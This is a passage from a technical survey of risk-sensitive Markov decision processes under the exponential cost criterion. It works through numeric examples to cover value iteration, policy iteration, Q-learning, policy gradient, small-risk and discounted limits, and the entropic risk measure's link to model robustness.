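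| Estimate of J* | $0 | $3,362 | $1,745 | $2,209 | $2,062 | $2,147 | $2,100 | $2,125 | $2,117 |

In round 1, the best action in condition 2 is to do nothing, because with one week left, defective products cost $3,000 and an overhaul costs $4,000. In that condition, the best action is to overhaul in round 2, to do nothing in round 3, and to overhaul in every round from 4 on.

The user can decide when to stop by using the bounds that each round gives on the optimal growth factor ρ. If one round multiplies the value of every state by a factor between ℓ and u, repeating the round shows that ρ also lies between ℓ and u. Murthy and colleagues prove this, and also that the policy chosen in that round has a growth factor of at most u. In round 8 the factors range from 7.83 to 8.56, so J* is between $2,058 and $2,148, and the policy chosen in that round costs at most $2,148.

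Value iteration can fail when a chain is periodic. If the manufacturer had to replace the machine in conditions 1, 2 and 3, the weekly cost would alternate between $0 and $6,000, and so would the algorithm's estimates, which would never reach the correct $3,000. The first convergence proof, by Bielecki, Hernández-Hernández and Pliska in 1999, excludes this case by assuming that the system can stay in its current state under every action. Under that assumption and irreducibility, the error shrinks by a fixed factor each time a set number of rounds passes.

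Cavazos-Cadena and Montes-de-Oca removed the assumption in 2003 by changing the model. For a constant κ between 0 and 1, they replace the tilted matrix M of each policy with (1 − κ)M + κI, where I is the identity matrix. This keeps the eigenvectors and changes each eigenvalue ρ to (1 − κ)ρ + κ, so the optimal policies stay the same and the user can recover the original J*. In the periodic example at λ = 1 per thousand dollars, the eigenvalues 20.1 and −20.1 have the same absolute value, which causes the oscillation. With κ = 0.5 they become 10.5 and −9.5, so the oscillation slowly dies out. The proof requires only a finite chain for which the Bellman equation has a solution.

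### Policy iteration

Policy iteration, which Howard and Matheson introduced for this problem, works with complete policies. It alternates between two steps.

1. Compute ρ and the eigenvector v of the tilted matrix of the current policy.
2. In each state, choose the action that minimises exp(λc(i,a)) × Σ_j P_ij(a) v_j. Keep the old action if it is among the best.

It stops when step 2 changes nothing, since v and ρ then solve the Bellman equation.

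Suppose the manufacturer starts by replacing the machine only in condition 3. At λ = 1 per thousand dollars, this policy has J_λ = $2,554. Relative to a new machine, being in condition 1 is as bad as a one-off cost of $1,502. In condition 2, an overhaul therefore scores $4,000 + $1,502 = $5,502 and a replacement scores $6,000. Doing nothing costs $3,000 this week, but adding the entropic risk measure of the next state brings its score to $7,270. The overhaul has the lowest score, and the new policy has J_λ = $2,117. The second round changes nothing, so this policy is optimal.

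In a finite chain that is irreducible under every stationary policy, each round that changes the policy lowers J_λ. Since the algorithm can't return to an earlier policy and there are finitely many policies, it stops at an optimal one. With infinitely many states, it may never stop. Under a Lyapunov condition slightly stronger than the one for existence, J_λ still decreases to J*, and v converges to the solution of the Bellman equation.

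Policy iteration usually needs few rounds, but each one requires finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. Value iteration takes less computation per round but needs more rounds.

### Modified policy iteration

Modified policy iteration chooses the best actions for the current v, then applies the resulting policy's tilted matrix m times to roughly approximate the eigenvector. It divides the entries by their sum and chooses actions again. With m = 1 this is value iteration, and as m grows it approaches policy iteration. In the machine example with m = 5, the algorithm settles on the overhaul policy the second time it chooses actions.

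Murthy and colleagues gave the first proof that the method converges for the exponential objective. The usual arguments don't apply. The proof for value iteration requires every step to minimise over all actions, but only the first of this method's m steps does. Policy iteration is guaranteed to lower J_λ in each round because it evaluates each policy exactly, which this method doesn't do. However, the upper bound u, the largest factor by which any state's value grows in one minimising step, never rises from one round to the next. The lower bound ℓ may fall.

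To show that u comes down to the optimal growth factor ρ*, they combine several rounds. The chain is irreducible under every policy and, after the change of model, can always stay where it is. After enough steps it can therefore reach any state from any other, whichever policies the algorithm chose on the way. This mixes the growth factors of the different states, and the proof gives constants k and γ, with γ between 0 and 1, such that

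u_n − ρ* ≤ (1 − γ)(u_{n−k} − ρ*) for every round n.

The error therefore shrinks geometrically. The constants depend on the model, and γ can be tiny, because k has to be large enough for any sequence of policies to connect all the states. Dividing by the sum of the entries keeps every entry above a fixed positive number, which the proof needs. The more common division by the value in one state did not yield this bound.

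Another experiment compared value iteration, policy iteration and modified policy iteration on randomly generated problems with costs between 0 and 1, running each until successive values differed by less than 10⁻⁷. Value iteration was always the slowest. Modified policy iteration was slower than policy iteration at very small m but faster at larger m. Its running time stayed almost constant beyond a fairly small m, probably because more accurate evaluation takes more time per round. Its advantage grew with the number of states and actions. Random problems tend to mix quickly, though, so the ranking might differ for a system like a long queue, which moves only one step at a time.

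### Jacobi-like value iteration

Anugu and colleagues use the reference state differently. Let n be this state and g a guess for J*. They consider the expected exponential of the sum of λ × (cost − g) from now until the system next reaches n, under the best policy for this quantity. When the system starts in n, this expectation is 1 if g equals J*, above 1 if g is too low, and below 1 if g is too high, so it shows which way to correct the guess.

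1. For each state, set the new v_i to the minimum over actions of exp(λ(c(i,a) − g)) × [P_in(a) + Σ_{j≠n} P_ij(a) v_j].
2. Add (γ/λ) log v_n to g, where γ is a step size between 0 and 1.

The bracket in step 1 counts arrival in n as 1, because the sum of costs ends there. The name comes from the Jacobi method for linear equations, which also computes all new values from the old ones. Their second algorithm, like the Gauss-Seidel method, uses each new value as soon as it is available.

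Both algorithms converge geometrically if the chain is irreducible under every stationary policy and the step sizes are small enough. Neither requires that the system be able to stay in its current state. In the periodic example, where ordinary value iteration alternates between $0 and $6,000, the Jacobi-like algorithm with γ = 0.25 and a first guess of $6,000 produces $4,500, $3,375, $2,906, $2,836, $2,900, $2,966 and $3,000.

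The first guess for g must not be below J*. If g is far too low, the exponential of the total until the next visit to n has an infinite expectation, and v has no limit. J_λ for any stationary policy is a safe choice. The possibility of an infinite expectation also makes the proof harder than for average cost, where the expected total until the next visit is always finite. Anugu and colleagues first show that g and v stay in a region where the limits exist, then prove the contraction only in that region.

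Experiments compared the algorithms with ordinary relative value iteration on two problems. In the first, the decision maker chooses how hard a single server works on a queue of limited length. The tests used different maximum lengths and risk factors, and the Gauss-Seidel version did particularly well at large risk factors. The second problem was to find the controls that make a random walk leave part of a graph as fast as possible, on both sparsely and densely connected graphs. Large step sizes made fast progress but did not always converge, and very small ones were slow, so the experiments started with large steps and reduced them once the values had nearly converged.

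| Algorithm | What one round computes | Conditions for convergence in a finite chain |
|---|---|---|
| Relative value iteration | One minimisation in each state | Irreducible, able to stay in each state; or any solvable problem after the change of model |
| Policy iteration | One eigenvector and one minimisation | Irreducible under every stationary policy |
| Modified policy iteration | One minimisation and m − 1 further steps | Irreducible, after the change of model, with bounded m |
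| Jacobi-like iteration | One minimisation and a correction of g | Irreducible, first guess not below J*, small steps |

### Q-learning

All of these algorithms need the transition probabilities. A decision maker who doesn't know them but can observe or simulate the system can replace the sum over next states with an observed next state. In the Bellman equation, this tends to give values that are too low, because the minimum is outside the sum and is therefore taken over several noisy estimates.

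Borkar's Q-learning algorithm, published in 2002, avoids this by storing a number Q(i,a) for every pair of state and action. Q(i,a) is proportional to exp(λc(i,a)) × Σ_j P_ij(a) v_j, so v_j is proportional to the smallest Q(j,b) over actions b. The minimum is now inside the sum, and one observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the whole expression. Suppose that the system takes action a in state i and moves to j. With a step size s, the algorithm updates

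Q(i,a) ← Q(i,a) + s × [exp(λc(i,a)) × min_b Q(j,b) / Q(i₀,a₀) − Q(i,a)].

The pair (i₀,a₀) is a fixed reference, and Q(i₀,a₀) stands in for the unknown growth factor, as in relative value iteration. Q converges with probability one if the chain is irreducible and aperiodic under every stationary policy, the algorithm tries all state-action pairs comparably often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The limit of Q(i₀,a₀) is exp(λJ*), and the best action in each state is the one with the smallest Q.

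For the sticky policy at λ = 1, with state A as the reference and only one action, the correct values are 2.46 for A and 38.5 for B. When the system is in B, the estimate from one transition is 42.5 if it stays there and 2.7 if it moves to A. These estimates average to 38.5 and never exceed 42.5, so the random errors in each update are limited.

The table of Q has one entry for each pair of state and action, which is too many for large systems. Approximating Q by a formula with fewer parameters is hard to justify in theory because the equation for Q contains a minimum over actions. The equation for a fixed policy has no minimum, and a linear approximation of v has guarantees. Borkar's actor-critic algorithm therefore estimates v for the current policy with fast updates and improves the policy with slower ones, so the estimate stays nearly up to date. In their 2023 survey, Biswas and Borkar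 described learning with this objective as wide open for further research.

### Why sampled exponentials are so noisy

We can estimate a policy's average cost from one long run, because the run's average converges to it. This doesn't work for J_λ, because taking the logarithm of the exponential of one run's cost just gives the cost back. Under the sticky policy, a long run would give an estimate of 0.5, while J_λ is 0.902.

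Averaging exp(λ × total cost) over many runs is correct in principle, but the average depends on rare runs. For the sticky policy at λ = 1 and T = 100, the variance of exp(total cost) is about 17,000 times the square of its mean, so it takes about 17,000 runs to bring the standard error down to the size of the mean. At T = 1,000 it would take more than 10⁴⁰ runs, which makes sampling infeasible for the longer runs that should bring the estimate closer to the long-run value.

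Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP*, split one long run into cycles between visits to a reference state. J_λ is the only number g for which

E[exp(λ × Σ (cost − g) over one cycle)] = 1.

An algorithm could raise its estimate of g after a cycle with an exponential above 1 and lower it after one below 1, but the exponential over one cycle can have infinite variance even when the estimate is exact.

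The sticky policy at λ = 1 shows how this happens. With state A as the reference, each further period in B contributes a factor of 0.9 × 1.103 = 0.993 to the expectation, so the expectation is finite. The variance depends on the square of the exponential, so its factor is 0.9 × 1.103² = 1.095, and the variance is infinite. Half of what cycles through B contribute to the expectation comes from stays of more than 98 periods, which occur in only about one cycle in 300,000. Until one occurs, the estimate will usually be too low, and when one does, a single update can throw it far off. At λ = 0.1 the variance factor is 0.97, so the variance is finite. It becomes infinite at λ ≈ 0.15, but someone who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't calculate this threshold in advance.

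Moharrami and colleagues cap the exponential at M to limit the effect of any single cycle. With a fixed M, the estimate converges to a value below J_λ. If M rises slowly while the step sizes shrink, the estimate converges to J_λ with probability one.

### Policy gradient

The same approach can improve a policy described by a vector of parameters θ, such as the weights in a formula that gives the probability of each action. Differentiating the cycle equation with respect to θ shows in which direction to change the parameters. Up to a positive factor, the gradient of J_λ is

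E[(sum over the cycle of λ × gradient of the cost + gradient of the log transition probability) × exp(λ × Σ (cost − J_λ) over the cycle)].

When θ only affects the choice of action, the system's unknown transition probabilities don't depend on it, so the second gradient reduces to the gradient of the policy's log probabilities, which the decision maker knows.

This expression contains the same exponential and can also have infinite variance. Cutting it off doesn't work, because the result is no longer the gradient of any cost and may point in the wrong direction. Moharrami and colleagues instead change the objective by replacing the exponential above the level M with the first five terms of its Taylor series around M, so it grows like a polynomial. The new objective is smooth, and for large M, it and its gradient are close to the originals uniformly in θ.

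The algorithm updates θ and the estimate of J_λ together after each cycle. With a fixed M, the gradient of the changed objective goes to zero with probability one. If M instead rises through a suitable sequence of levels, the gradient of J_λ itself goes to zero with probability one. The result assumes that all the policies in the family, and their limits, give irreducible and aperiodic chains with a common reference state. It guarantees only a stationary point, meaning a policy that no small change of θ improves to first order, so there may be much better policies elsewhere.

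In preliminary simulations, levels of the form M = s^(−β), where s is the current step size and β is a constant, always worked. Moharrami and colleagues proved that this choice is sufficient for estimating the J_λ of a fixed policy, but could not prove it for the full algorithm. Their theorem also does not bound the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. For the exponential objective, such finite-time guarantees have mainly covered value-based methods on tasks that end after a fixed number of periods. Murthy and colleagues present their convergence rate for modified policy iteration as a possible first step toward guarantees for long-run learning, since many learning algorithms also alternate between rough evaluation and improvement.

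## What happens to the best policy as the risk factor goes to zero?

The algorithms for the multiplicative Bellman equation all take λ as given. Someone who cares mostly about average cost might pick a tiny λ and expect nearly the same answer as at λ = 0. This assumes that, as λ goes to zero, the lowest achievable J_λ, written J*_λ, approaches the lowest average cost J*_0. It also assumes that the policies that achieve J*_λ approach risk-neutral optimal policies. The first claim is easier to prove, but it doesn't determine which policy to use.

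### The optimal value

For λ > 0, every policy's J_λ is at least its average cost, so J*_λ ≥ J*_0 without any assumptions. If J_λ for some risk-neutral optimal policy falls to its average cost as λ goes to 0, then J*_λ converges to J*_0, regardless of how the other policies behave.

In a finite irreducible chain such a policy always exists. On larger state spaces, the span-contraction theorem of Di Masi and Stettner guarantees one for small risk factors. It bounds the spread D of the Bellman solution h, and the bound falls to r/(1 − δ) as λ goes to zero, where r is the range of the costs and δ is an upper bound on how much the transition probabilities can differ between state-action pairs.

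The argument from Hoeffding's lemma that bounded J_λ for a fixed policy also works on the Bellman equation, and gives

0 ≤ J*_λ − J*_0 ≤ λD²/8.

For the two-state system this bound is about 3.1λ, but the true gap is only 0.125λ, because the switching policy is available.

Stettner notes that a small λ can replace his second mixing condition, the bounded ratio between transition probabilities from different starting states. In *Infinite Horizon Risk Sensitive Control of Discrete Time Markov Processes under Minorization Property*, Di Masi and Stettner also weaken the first condition. They assume a set of states in which the system has a fixed chance of starting afresh, with its next state drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on the present state or action. They also require exp(λ × r × time until the next fresh start) to have a finite expectation. If the chance of still waiting falls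 by 10% each period and r is 1, this allows λ up to about 0.105.

The value can also fail to converge to the average cost as λ goes to 0. Chávez-Rodríguez and colleagues proved that J*_λ is continuous at 0 under their version of the simultaneous Doeblin condition. Their chain with two long branches violates the condition, and it has an average cost of 0 but a J_λ of 1 for every λ > 0.

Suppose we let the decision maker stay in that chain's central state, between the branches, for another period at a cost of 0.01. A risk-neutral decision maker who starts there enters the branches, at an average cost of 0. At any positive λ, entering even once gives a J_λ of 1, so the best policy is to stay forever at a cost of 0.01 per period. The optimal value jumps by only 0.01 at λ = 0, but the unique risk-neutral optimum is not optimal for any positive λ.

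### When the risk-neutral policy survives

In a finite model that mixes well, the best policy can't switch infinitely often as the risk factor λ goes to zero. Bäuerle and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and the same two mixing conditions as Stettner. There are then finitely many stationary policies, and each has a J_λ that is an analytic function of λ. Any two of these functions are either identical or equal only at isolated points, so they cross finitely often on a bounded range of λ, and their order stays fixed between crossings.

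The line of risk factors therefore splits into closed intervals. One policy is optimal throughout each interval, and any other policy that is optimal inside it is either equivalent to the first for every λ or ties with it only at isolated points. Where two intervals meet, at least two policies are optimal. The optimal value J*_λ is continuous but may have a corner at each endpoint.

If the risk-neutral optimal policy is unique, its cost at λ = 0 is strictly lower than that of every other policy. By continuity, this remains true for small positive and small negative λ, so the same policy remains optimal.

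How small is small? Let g be the amount by which the runner-up's average cost exceeds the best one, and s the spread of h under the best policy. The best policy's J_λ is at most its average cost plus λs²/8, while every rival's J_λ is at least its own average cost. The best policy is therefore safe for

0 ≤ λ ≤ 8g/s².

When the sticky policy earns a rebate of 0.05 per period, the guarantee that it beats the switching policy holds up to λ = 0.016, while the exact crossing is at λ = 0.0507. For the manufacturer's machine, g is about $61 and s is $4,333, so the guarantee for the overhaul policy ends at 0.026 per thousand dollars, although that policy is still optimal at 1 per thousand dollars. The guarantee is conservative, but computing it requires only the risk-neutral solution.

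### How ties break

By continuity, a policy that is optimal for a sequence of risk factors tending to 0 is also optimal at 0. But if several policies are optimal at 0, some of them may not be optimal for any other risk factor.

Bäuerle and colleagues show this with an example that has three actions. The cost of the next period is −1, 0 or 1, and its probabilities depend only on the action. The costs here are the negatives of the paper's rewards, and λ is the negative of its risk parameter. The costs −1 and 1 each have probability 0.1 under action 1, 0.2 under action 2 and 0.3 under action 3, and the cost is otherwise 0. Every action has mean cost 0, so every policy is risk-neutral optimal.

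| | Variance | J at λ = −1 | J at λ = 0 | J at λ = 0.1 | J at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.2 | −0.103 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.103 |
| Action 2 | 0.4 | −0.197 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.197 |
| Action 3 | 0.6 | −0.282 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.282 |

Action 1 is the only optimal choice for every positive λ, and action 3 is for every negative λ. Always choosing action 2 is optimal only at λ = 0. A standard algorithm for the risk-neutral problem could return any of the three, since all three are optimal in that problem.

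The expansion of J_λ in powers of λ determines which policy is best when λ is close to zero. For small positive λ, it is the policy with the lowest long-run variance among those with the lowest average cost. If the variances are also equal, the policy with the lowest third cumulant is best, then the lowest fourth, and so on. For small negative λ, the same comparisons apply in the same order, but higher values of the variance and the other even cumulants are better, because their terms contain an odd power of λ.

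Another of their examples gets as far as the third cumulant. The costs are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Action 1 gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and action 2 gives them 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Both have mean 0 and variance 2.2. The third moment is 0 for action 1 and −1.2 for action 2, whose extreme outcomes are more often cheap than expensive. The difference between the two moment generating functions, action 1 minus action 2, works out as

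0.1 × (z − 1)³(z + 1)/z², where z = e^λ.

The difference in λJ_λ between action 1 and action 2 has the same sign as λ, so J_λ is lower for action 2 at every λ except 0. At λ = 0.1, J_λ is 0.1097 for action 1 and 0.1077 for action 2, and the gap of 0.002 matches the third-cumulant term. At λ = 1, the values are 0.888 and 0.777. Action 1 is optimal only at λ = 0, and in this example risk-averse and risk-seeking decision makers both prefer action 2.

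### A change that the variance doesn't predict

When the risk factor is further from 0, the best policy may change in ways that the mean and variance do not indicate. In a third example, the costs are 0, 1, 2 and 3 after using a constant to convert rewards into non-negative costs. Action 1 gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and action 2 gives them 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1.

| | Mean | Variance | Third cumulant | J at λ = 0.5 | J at λ = 0.962 | J at λ = 2 |
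|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1.3 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 1.570 | 1.823 | 2.250 |
| Action 2 | 1.4 | 1.04 | −0.31 | 1.641 | 1.823 | 2.115 |

Action 1 has both the lower mean and the lower variance, so the mean-plus-variance formula ranks it first at every positive λ. But the highest cost is twice as likely under action 1, and for a sufficiently risk-averse decision maker this outweighs the lower mean and variance. With z = e^λ, the difference between the moment generating functions is 0.1 × (z − 1)(z² − 3z + 1), and the quadratic factor is zero at z = (3 ± √5)/2, or λ ≈ ±0.962. Action 1 is optimal between these two values of λ and action 2 is optimal outside them. With the third cumulant added, the formula predicts a switch to action 2 for positive λ, at about 0.88.

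Action 2 is thus optimal on two separate, unbounded intervals of the risk factor. On the negative interval, it is optimal because it makes the zero-cost outcome more likely, with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2.

Bäuerle and colleagues also prove a result for very large λ. Each policy's J_λ rises to a limit as λ grows, and if one policy's limit is lower than all the others, that policy is the unique optimum for all sufficiently large λ. The result doesn't apply to these three examples because every action can produce the highest cost period after period, so all the limits equal that cost.

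### Discounting makes the risk factor shrink

Much of the practical work on sequential decisions, and most of reinforcement learning, discounts later costs instead of averaging them. With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, a cost t periods from now counts β^t times as much, and the objective is the entropic risk measure of the discounted total:

(1/λ) × log E[exp(λ × Σ_t β^t × cost in period t)].

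No division by the horizon is necessary, because the total is finite when the costs are bounded.

After t periods, past costs factor out of the exponential, as they do without discounting. The remaining costs, measured from the new starting point, are multiplied by λβ^t instead of λ, so the decision maker faces the original problem with a smaller risk factor. Gambles over distant costs involve small amounts once discounted, and the exponential is nearly linear over small amounts.

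In the discounted problem, the effective risk factor at time t is λβ^t. For a risk-neutral decision maker, λ = 0, so the risk factor stays at 0 and some stationary policy is optimal. At any other λ, the best action in a given state may depend on how much time has passed. The discounted Bellman equation links the value at risk factor λ to the value at λβ, which is linked to the value at λβ², and so on.

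Bäuerle and colleagues adapt an example from Jaquette, who studied this problem in the 1970s. Every second period the decision maker chooses between two options. The gamble pays 8 with probability 0.5, and the safer option pays 1 immediately plus 8 with probability 0.1. Under either option, the 8 arrives one period after the choice. Winnings are negative costs, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. The table shows what each round is worth to the decision maker in present terms, which is the negative of the certain equivalent of its cost.

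| Round | Effective risk factor | Gamble | Safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.675 | 1.103 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.380 | 0.315 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.117 | 0.085 |

The safer option is better in round 1, and the gamble is better in every later round, once the effective risk factor has dropped below 0.456. Always gambling is worth 1.21 in total, and always choosing the safer option is worth 1.53. Choosing the safer option once and then gambling is worth 1.64, more than any stationary policy.

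*Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) gives an example with three options, where β = 0.95, λ = 1 and the prize is 7. In each round, the decision maker can pay 1 for an 80% chance of the prize, take a 50% chance for free, or receive 1 and accept a 20% chance. The best plan is to receive 1 in the first four rounds and pay for the 80% chance from then on. It is worth 22.8, against 21.4, 15.5 and 15.6 for the three stationary policies. The best plan never uses the free option, although that option lies between the other two in both price and odds.

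### Policies that become stationary

In both examples the decision maker changes once and then keeps the new choice. This illustrates a general result for finite models that Jaquette stated first. For every β there is a threshold λ_β > 0 such that one stationary policy is optimal for all risk factors between 0 and λ_β. Since λβ^t shrinks to 0, it eventually falls below the threshold, and from then on the decision maker can use that stationary policy. Such a plan is called "ultimately stationary".

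The 2026 paper reports that several steps of Jaquette's proof could not be followed and that one inequality in it is false as stated, so it gives a new proof with three main steps.

1. The moment generating function of the discounted total is analytic in λ for each stationary policy. There are finitely many policies and states, so close enough to 0 the ranking of the policies no longer changes. Let u be the best one.
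2. Suppose that using some other rule once and then returning to u beat u for small λ. Using that rule twice, three times and so on would then be at least as good. In the limit, using it forever would beat u, which contradicts step 1.
3. If no single deviation helps, no sequence of deviations does either. One can remove the deviations from a finite sequence one at a time, starting with the last, without raising the cost, and those beyond a distant period barely matter because of discounting.

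Mixing plays no part in this proof, but finiteness does. With infinitely many states, there may be no optimal plan that ever becomes stationary.

### Letting the discount factor go to 1

A common way to solve an average-cost problem is to solve a discounted one with the discount factor β close to 1. In the risk-neutral case, the theory behind this goes back to Blackwell's 1962 paper on dynamic programming. In a finite model, some stationary policy is optimal for every β close enough to 1, and that policy also has the lowest average cost.

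When λ ≠ 0, this result can't hold as stated, because the discounted problem may have no optimal stationary policy for any β below 1. Bäuerle and colleagues proved a replacement in 2024. For any fixed λ and period n, if β is close enough to 1, the rule that an optimal discounted plan uses in period n is optimal for the long-run objective J_λ when applied forever. How close β must be depends on n.

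The lottery with the prize of 8 shows why. Under the long-run objective with λ = 1, the gamble is worth 0.35 per period and the safer option 0.55, so the safer option is best. At β = 0.5 the decision maker chooses it for one round, at β = 0.99 for 28 rounds and at β = 0.999 for 273. Any given round is eventually among the safe ones. But for every β below 1, the decision maker still ends up gambling forever, so the policy at the far end of the plan is wrong for the long-run problem. (Their own version adds a small chance of other moves so that the mixing conditions hold.)

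Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, describe this as two different limits. The early part of the plan reflects the limit where λ is fixed and β goes to 1, and the late part reflects the limit where β is fixed and the risk factor goes to 0. The two agree when λ is small enough. In this lottery, the long-run optimum switches from the gamble to the safer option as λ rises past about 0.58, so at λ = 0.5 and β close to 1, the decision maker gambles in every round.

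The values need care too. In the risk-neutral case, (1 − β) times the discounted total converges to the average cost. With λ > 0, the later periods have smaller effective risk factors, so the same product converges to the average of J over all risk factors between 0 and λ. For the switching policy at λ = 1, this limit is 0.561, while J_λ is 0.620. The fix is to compare two discounted problems. If V(λ) is the discounted value at risk factor λ, then

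λV(λ) − λβV(λβ) → λJ_λ as β → 1,

because the difference isolates what the first period contributes at the full risk factor.

The proof of the 2024 theorem uses the same differences. For each n, the discounted Bellman equation at risk factor λβ^n links the states' relative values in period n to those in period n + 1. As β goes to 1, λβ^n goes to λ for each fixed n, so in the limit the same equation links every pair of consecutive periods. The operator in that equation is a contraction on functions of bounded spread, so the relative values must be the same in every period and therefore solve the long-run Bellman equation.

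### Moment optimality

Because of the threshold λ_β, risk-sensitive methods may be useful even to someone who is risk-neutral. If several policies have the lowest expected discounted cost, solving the problem with a tiny positive λ picks one of them, and the 2026 paper identifies which. The moments of the discounted total cost are, up to factorials, the coefficients in the power series of its moment generating function. For small positive λ, the better of two policies is therefore the one with the smaller value of the first moment in which they differ. A policy is "moment optimal" if, from every starting state, it has the lowest mean, then the lowest second moment among the policies with that mean, then the lowest third moment, and so on. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that a stationary policy is moment optimal exactly when it is optimal for all λ from 0 up to some positive threshold. Among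 policies with equal means, the one with the lowest second moment also has the lowest variance, so this is the discounted counterpart of how ties are broken in the long-run problem.

Choosing λ is difficult because nobody knows the threshold in advance and it can be very small. The same paper gives an example with a single choice between two lotteries. Lottery a costs 1 or −1 with equal probability. Lottery b costs 1.8 with probability 0.1 and −0.2 otherwise. Both have mean 0, but the variance is 1 for a and 0.36 for b. Lottery a also includes fixed payments whose discounted value is a gain of (β − 0.5)².

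For every β other than 0.5, that gain makes a the unique risk-neutral optimum. If β is close to 0.5, the gain is tiny, and the lower variance of b outweighs it once λ exceeds about 12.5 × (β − 0.5)². At β = 0.51 this threshold is 0.00125, so a solver with λ = 0.01 would return b, the wrong lottery for a risk-neutral user. At β = 0.5 the means tie, and b is optimal from λ = 0 to 3.49. Above that, its rare cost of 1.8 outweighs its lower variance.

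## Why does the same objective protect against a wrong model?

The calculations so far assume that the decision maker knows the transition probabilities. In practice these come from records or guesswork, and a policy that is best under the estimated model may do badly in the real system. Minimising J_λ gives some protection against this because the entropic risk measure equals a worst-case mean cost over other models, with a penalty that grows as a model moves away from the original one.

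### Relative entropy

The penalty uses relative entropy, which statisticians also call the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P and Q are two probability models for the same outcomes, the relative entropy of Q from P is

D(Q‖P) = Σ_x Q(x) × log(Q(x)/P(x)).

The logarithm compares the probabilities of an outcome x under the two models, and the sum averages this over outcomes drawn from Q. By Jensen's inequality, D(Q‖P) is never negative, and it is zero only if the models are identical. It is infinite if Q allows an outcome that P rules out. If P is a fair coin and Q lands heads 60% of the time, D(Q‖P) is 0.0201. Swapping P and Q gives 0.0204, so relative entropy isn't symmetric and therefore isn't a distance in the strict sense.

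Relative entropy adds up over time. If P and Q are Markov chains, the relative entropy between their paths is the sum of the expected relative entropies of the single steps. Per period it settles at

r(Q) = Σ_i π_i × Σ_j Q_ij log(Q_ij/P_ij),

where π is the stationary distribution of Q.

### The variational formula

For any bounded random cost Z and any λ > 0,

(1/λ) log E_P[exp(λZ)] = max over models Q of {E_Q[Z] − (1/λ) × D(Q‖P)}.

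To prove it, let M = E_P[exp(λZ)] and define a tilted model Q* that gives each outcome x the probability P(x) × exp(λZ(x))/M. Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy gives, for any Q,

D(Q‖Q*) = D(Q‖P) − λE_Q[Z] + log M.

The left side is never negative, so log M ≥ λE_Q[Z] − D(Q‖P), with equality only when Q = Q*. Dividing by λ gives the formula. Moharrami and colleagues prove it this way for finitely many outcomes and call it the Donsker-Varadhan or Gibbs variational formula. Anugu and colleagues state it for bounded costs on general spaces, where Q* is again the only maximiser.

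In the coin flip between no bill and a bill of $200, with λ = 0.01 per dollar, the tilted model raises the chance of the bill from 50% to 88%, which makes the mean cost $176. The tilted model's relative entropy with respect to the fair coin is 0.328, and dividing by λ gives a penalty of $33. Subtracting the penalty from the mean cost gives the certain equivalent of $143.

For λ < 0, dividing by λ reverses the inequality and turns the maximum into a minimum, so versions of the formula with an infimum are correct only for negative λ. A risk-averse decision maker acts as if an adversary chose the model, and a risk-seeking one as if a helper did. Kataoka and colleagues note that a recent method that pits the controller against an adversary is equivalent to risk-averse control and so can't represent risk-seeking behaviour.

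### The guarantee

Because the right side of the formula is a maximum, every single model Q gives an inequality. Applying it to the total cost over T periods, dividing by T and letting T grow gives

average cost under Q ≤ J_λ + r(Q)/λ.

The decision maker computes J_λ from the model P. The left side is the ordinary average cost in the real system Q, which need not be a Markov chain. Its transition probabilities may change over time or depend on the past, as long as r(Q), the relative entropy per period, is finite.

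Suppose the sticky policy's real chance of leaving the costly state B is 0.08 instead of 0.10. The real average cost is then 0.556 instead of 0.5, and the relative entropy is 0.0013 per period. At λ = 0.1 the upper bound on the real average cost is 0.607 + 0.013 = 0.62, where the second term is the relative entropy divided by λ. At λ = 0.034 the bound is 0.577. A smaller λ lowers J_λ but raises the model-error term, so an intermediate λ gives the tightest bound. As λ goes to 0, the model-error term grows without limit for any fixed error, and the bound becomes useless.

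The guarantee covers only the mean cost in the real system. A decision maker who wants to bound the risk-sensitive cost under Q needs a stronger measure of model error. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is (1/(α − 1)) × log E_P[(Q/P)^α], and it tends to relative entropy as α goes to 1. Hölder's inequality gives, for any ν > λ,

J_λ under Q ≤ J_ν under P + (1/ν) × (Rényi divergence of order ν/(ν − λ) per period).

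*Robust bounds on risk sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (2015) develops bounds of this kind, which also apply to the probabilities of rare events. Letting λ go to 0 with ν fixed recovers the guarantee for the mean.

### A game with an adversary

Moharrami and colleagues prove that the inequality becomes an equality for the worst Q. For an irreducible aperiodic chain with finitely many states,

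J_λ = max over Markov chains Q of {average cost under Q − r(Q)/λ}.

The maximising chain comes from the solution h of the multiplicative Poisson equation:

Q_ij = P_ij × exp(λh_j) / Σ_k P_ik exp(λh_k).

The worst-case model reweights each transition probability by how bad it is to arrive in the next state. Over a finite horizon, this model changes as the end approaches, because a costly state can do less harm when few periods remain. No fixed chain therefore attains the finite-horizon maximum, but the effect of the last periods vanishes in the long-run average.

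The survey by Biswas and Borkar gives a version of the formula for the largest eigenvalue of any irreducible nonnegative matrix, but it prints the row sum κ_i where it should have log κ_i. For the 1×1 matrix with entry 2, the logarithm of the eigenvalue is about 0.69, but the printed formula gives 2. For the tilted matrix, κ_i is exp(λc_i), so log κ_i is λc_i, as expected.

When the decision maker also chooses actions, applying the variational formula to the Bellman equation gives

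J* + h_i = min over a, max over q, of [c(i,a) + Σ_j q_j h_j − (1/λ) × D(q‖P_i(a))],

where P_i(a) is the model's distribution of the next state. This is the optimality equation of a zero-sum game. The controller picks an action, and the adversary picks the distribution q of the next state and pays for departing from the model. The order of moves doesn't matter. If the adversary announced in advance that it would reweight the next state by exp(λh_j) after every action, each action would still score at least J* + h_i by the Bellman equation, so the controller could not get below J*.

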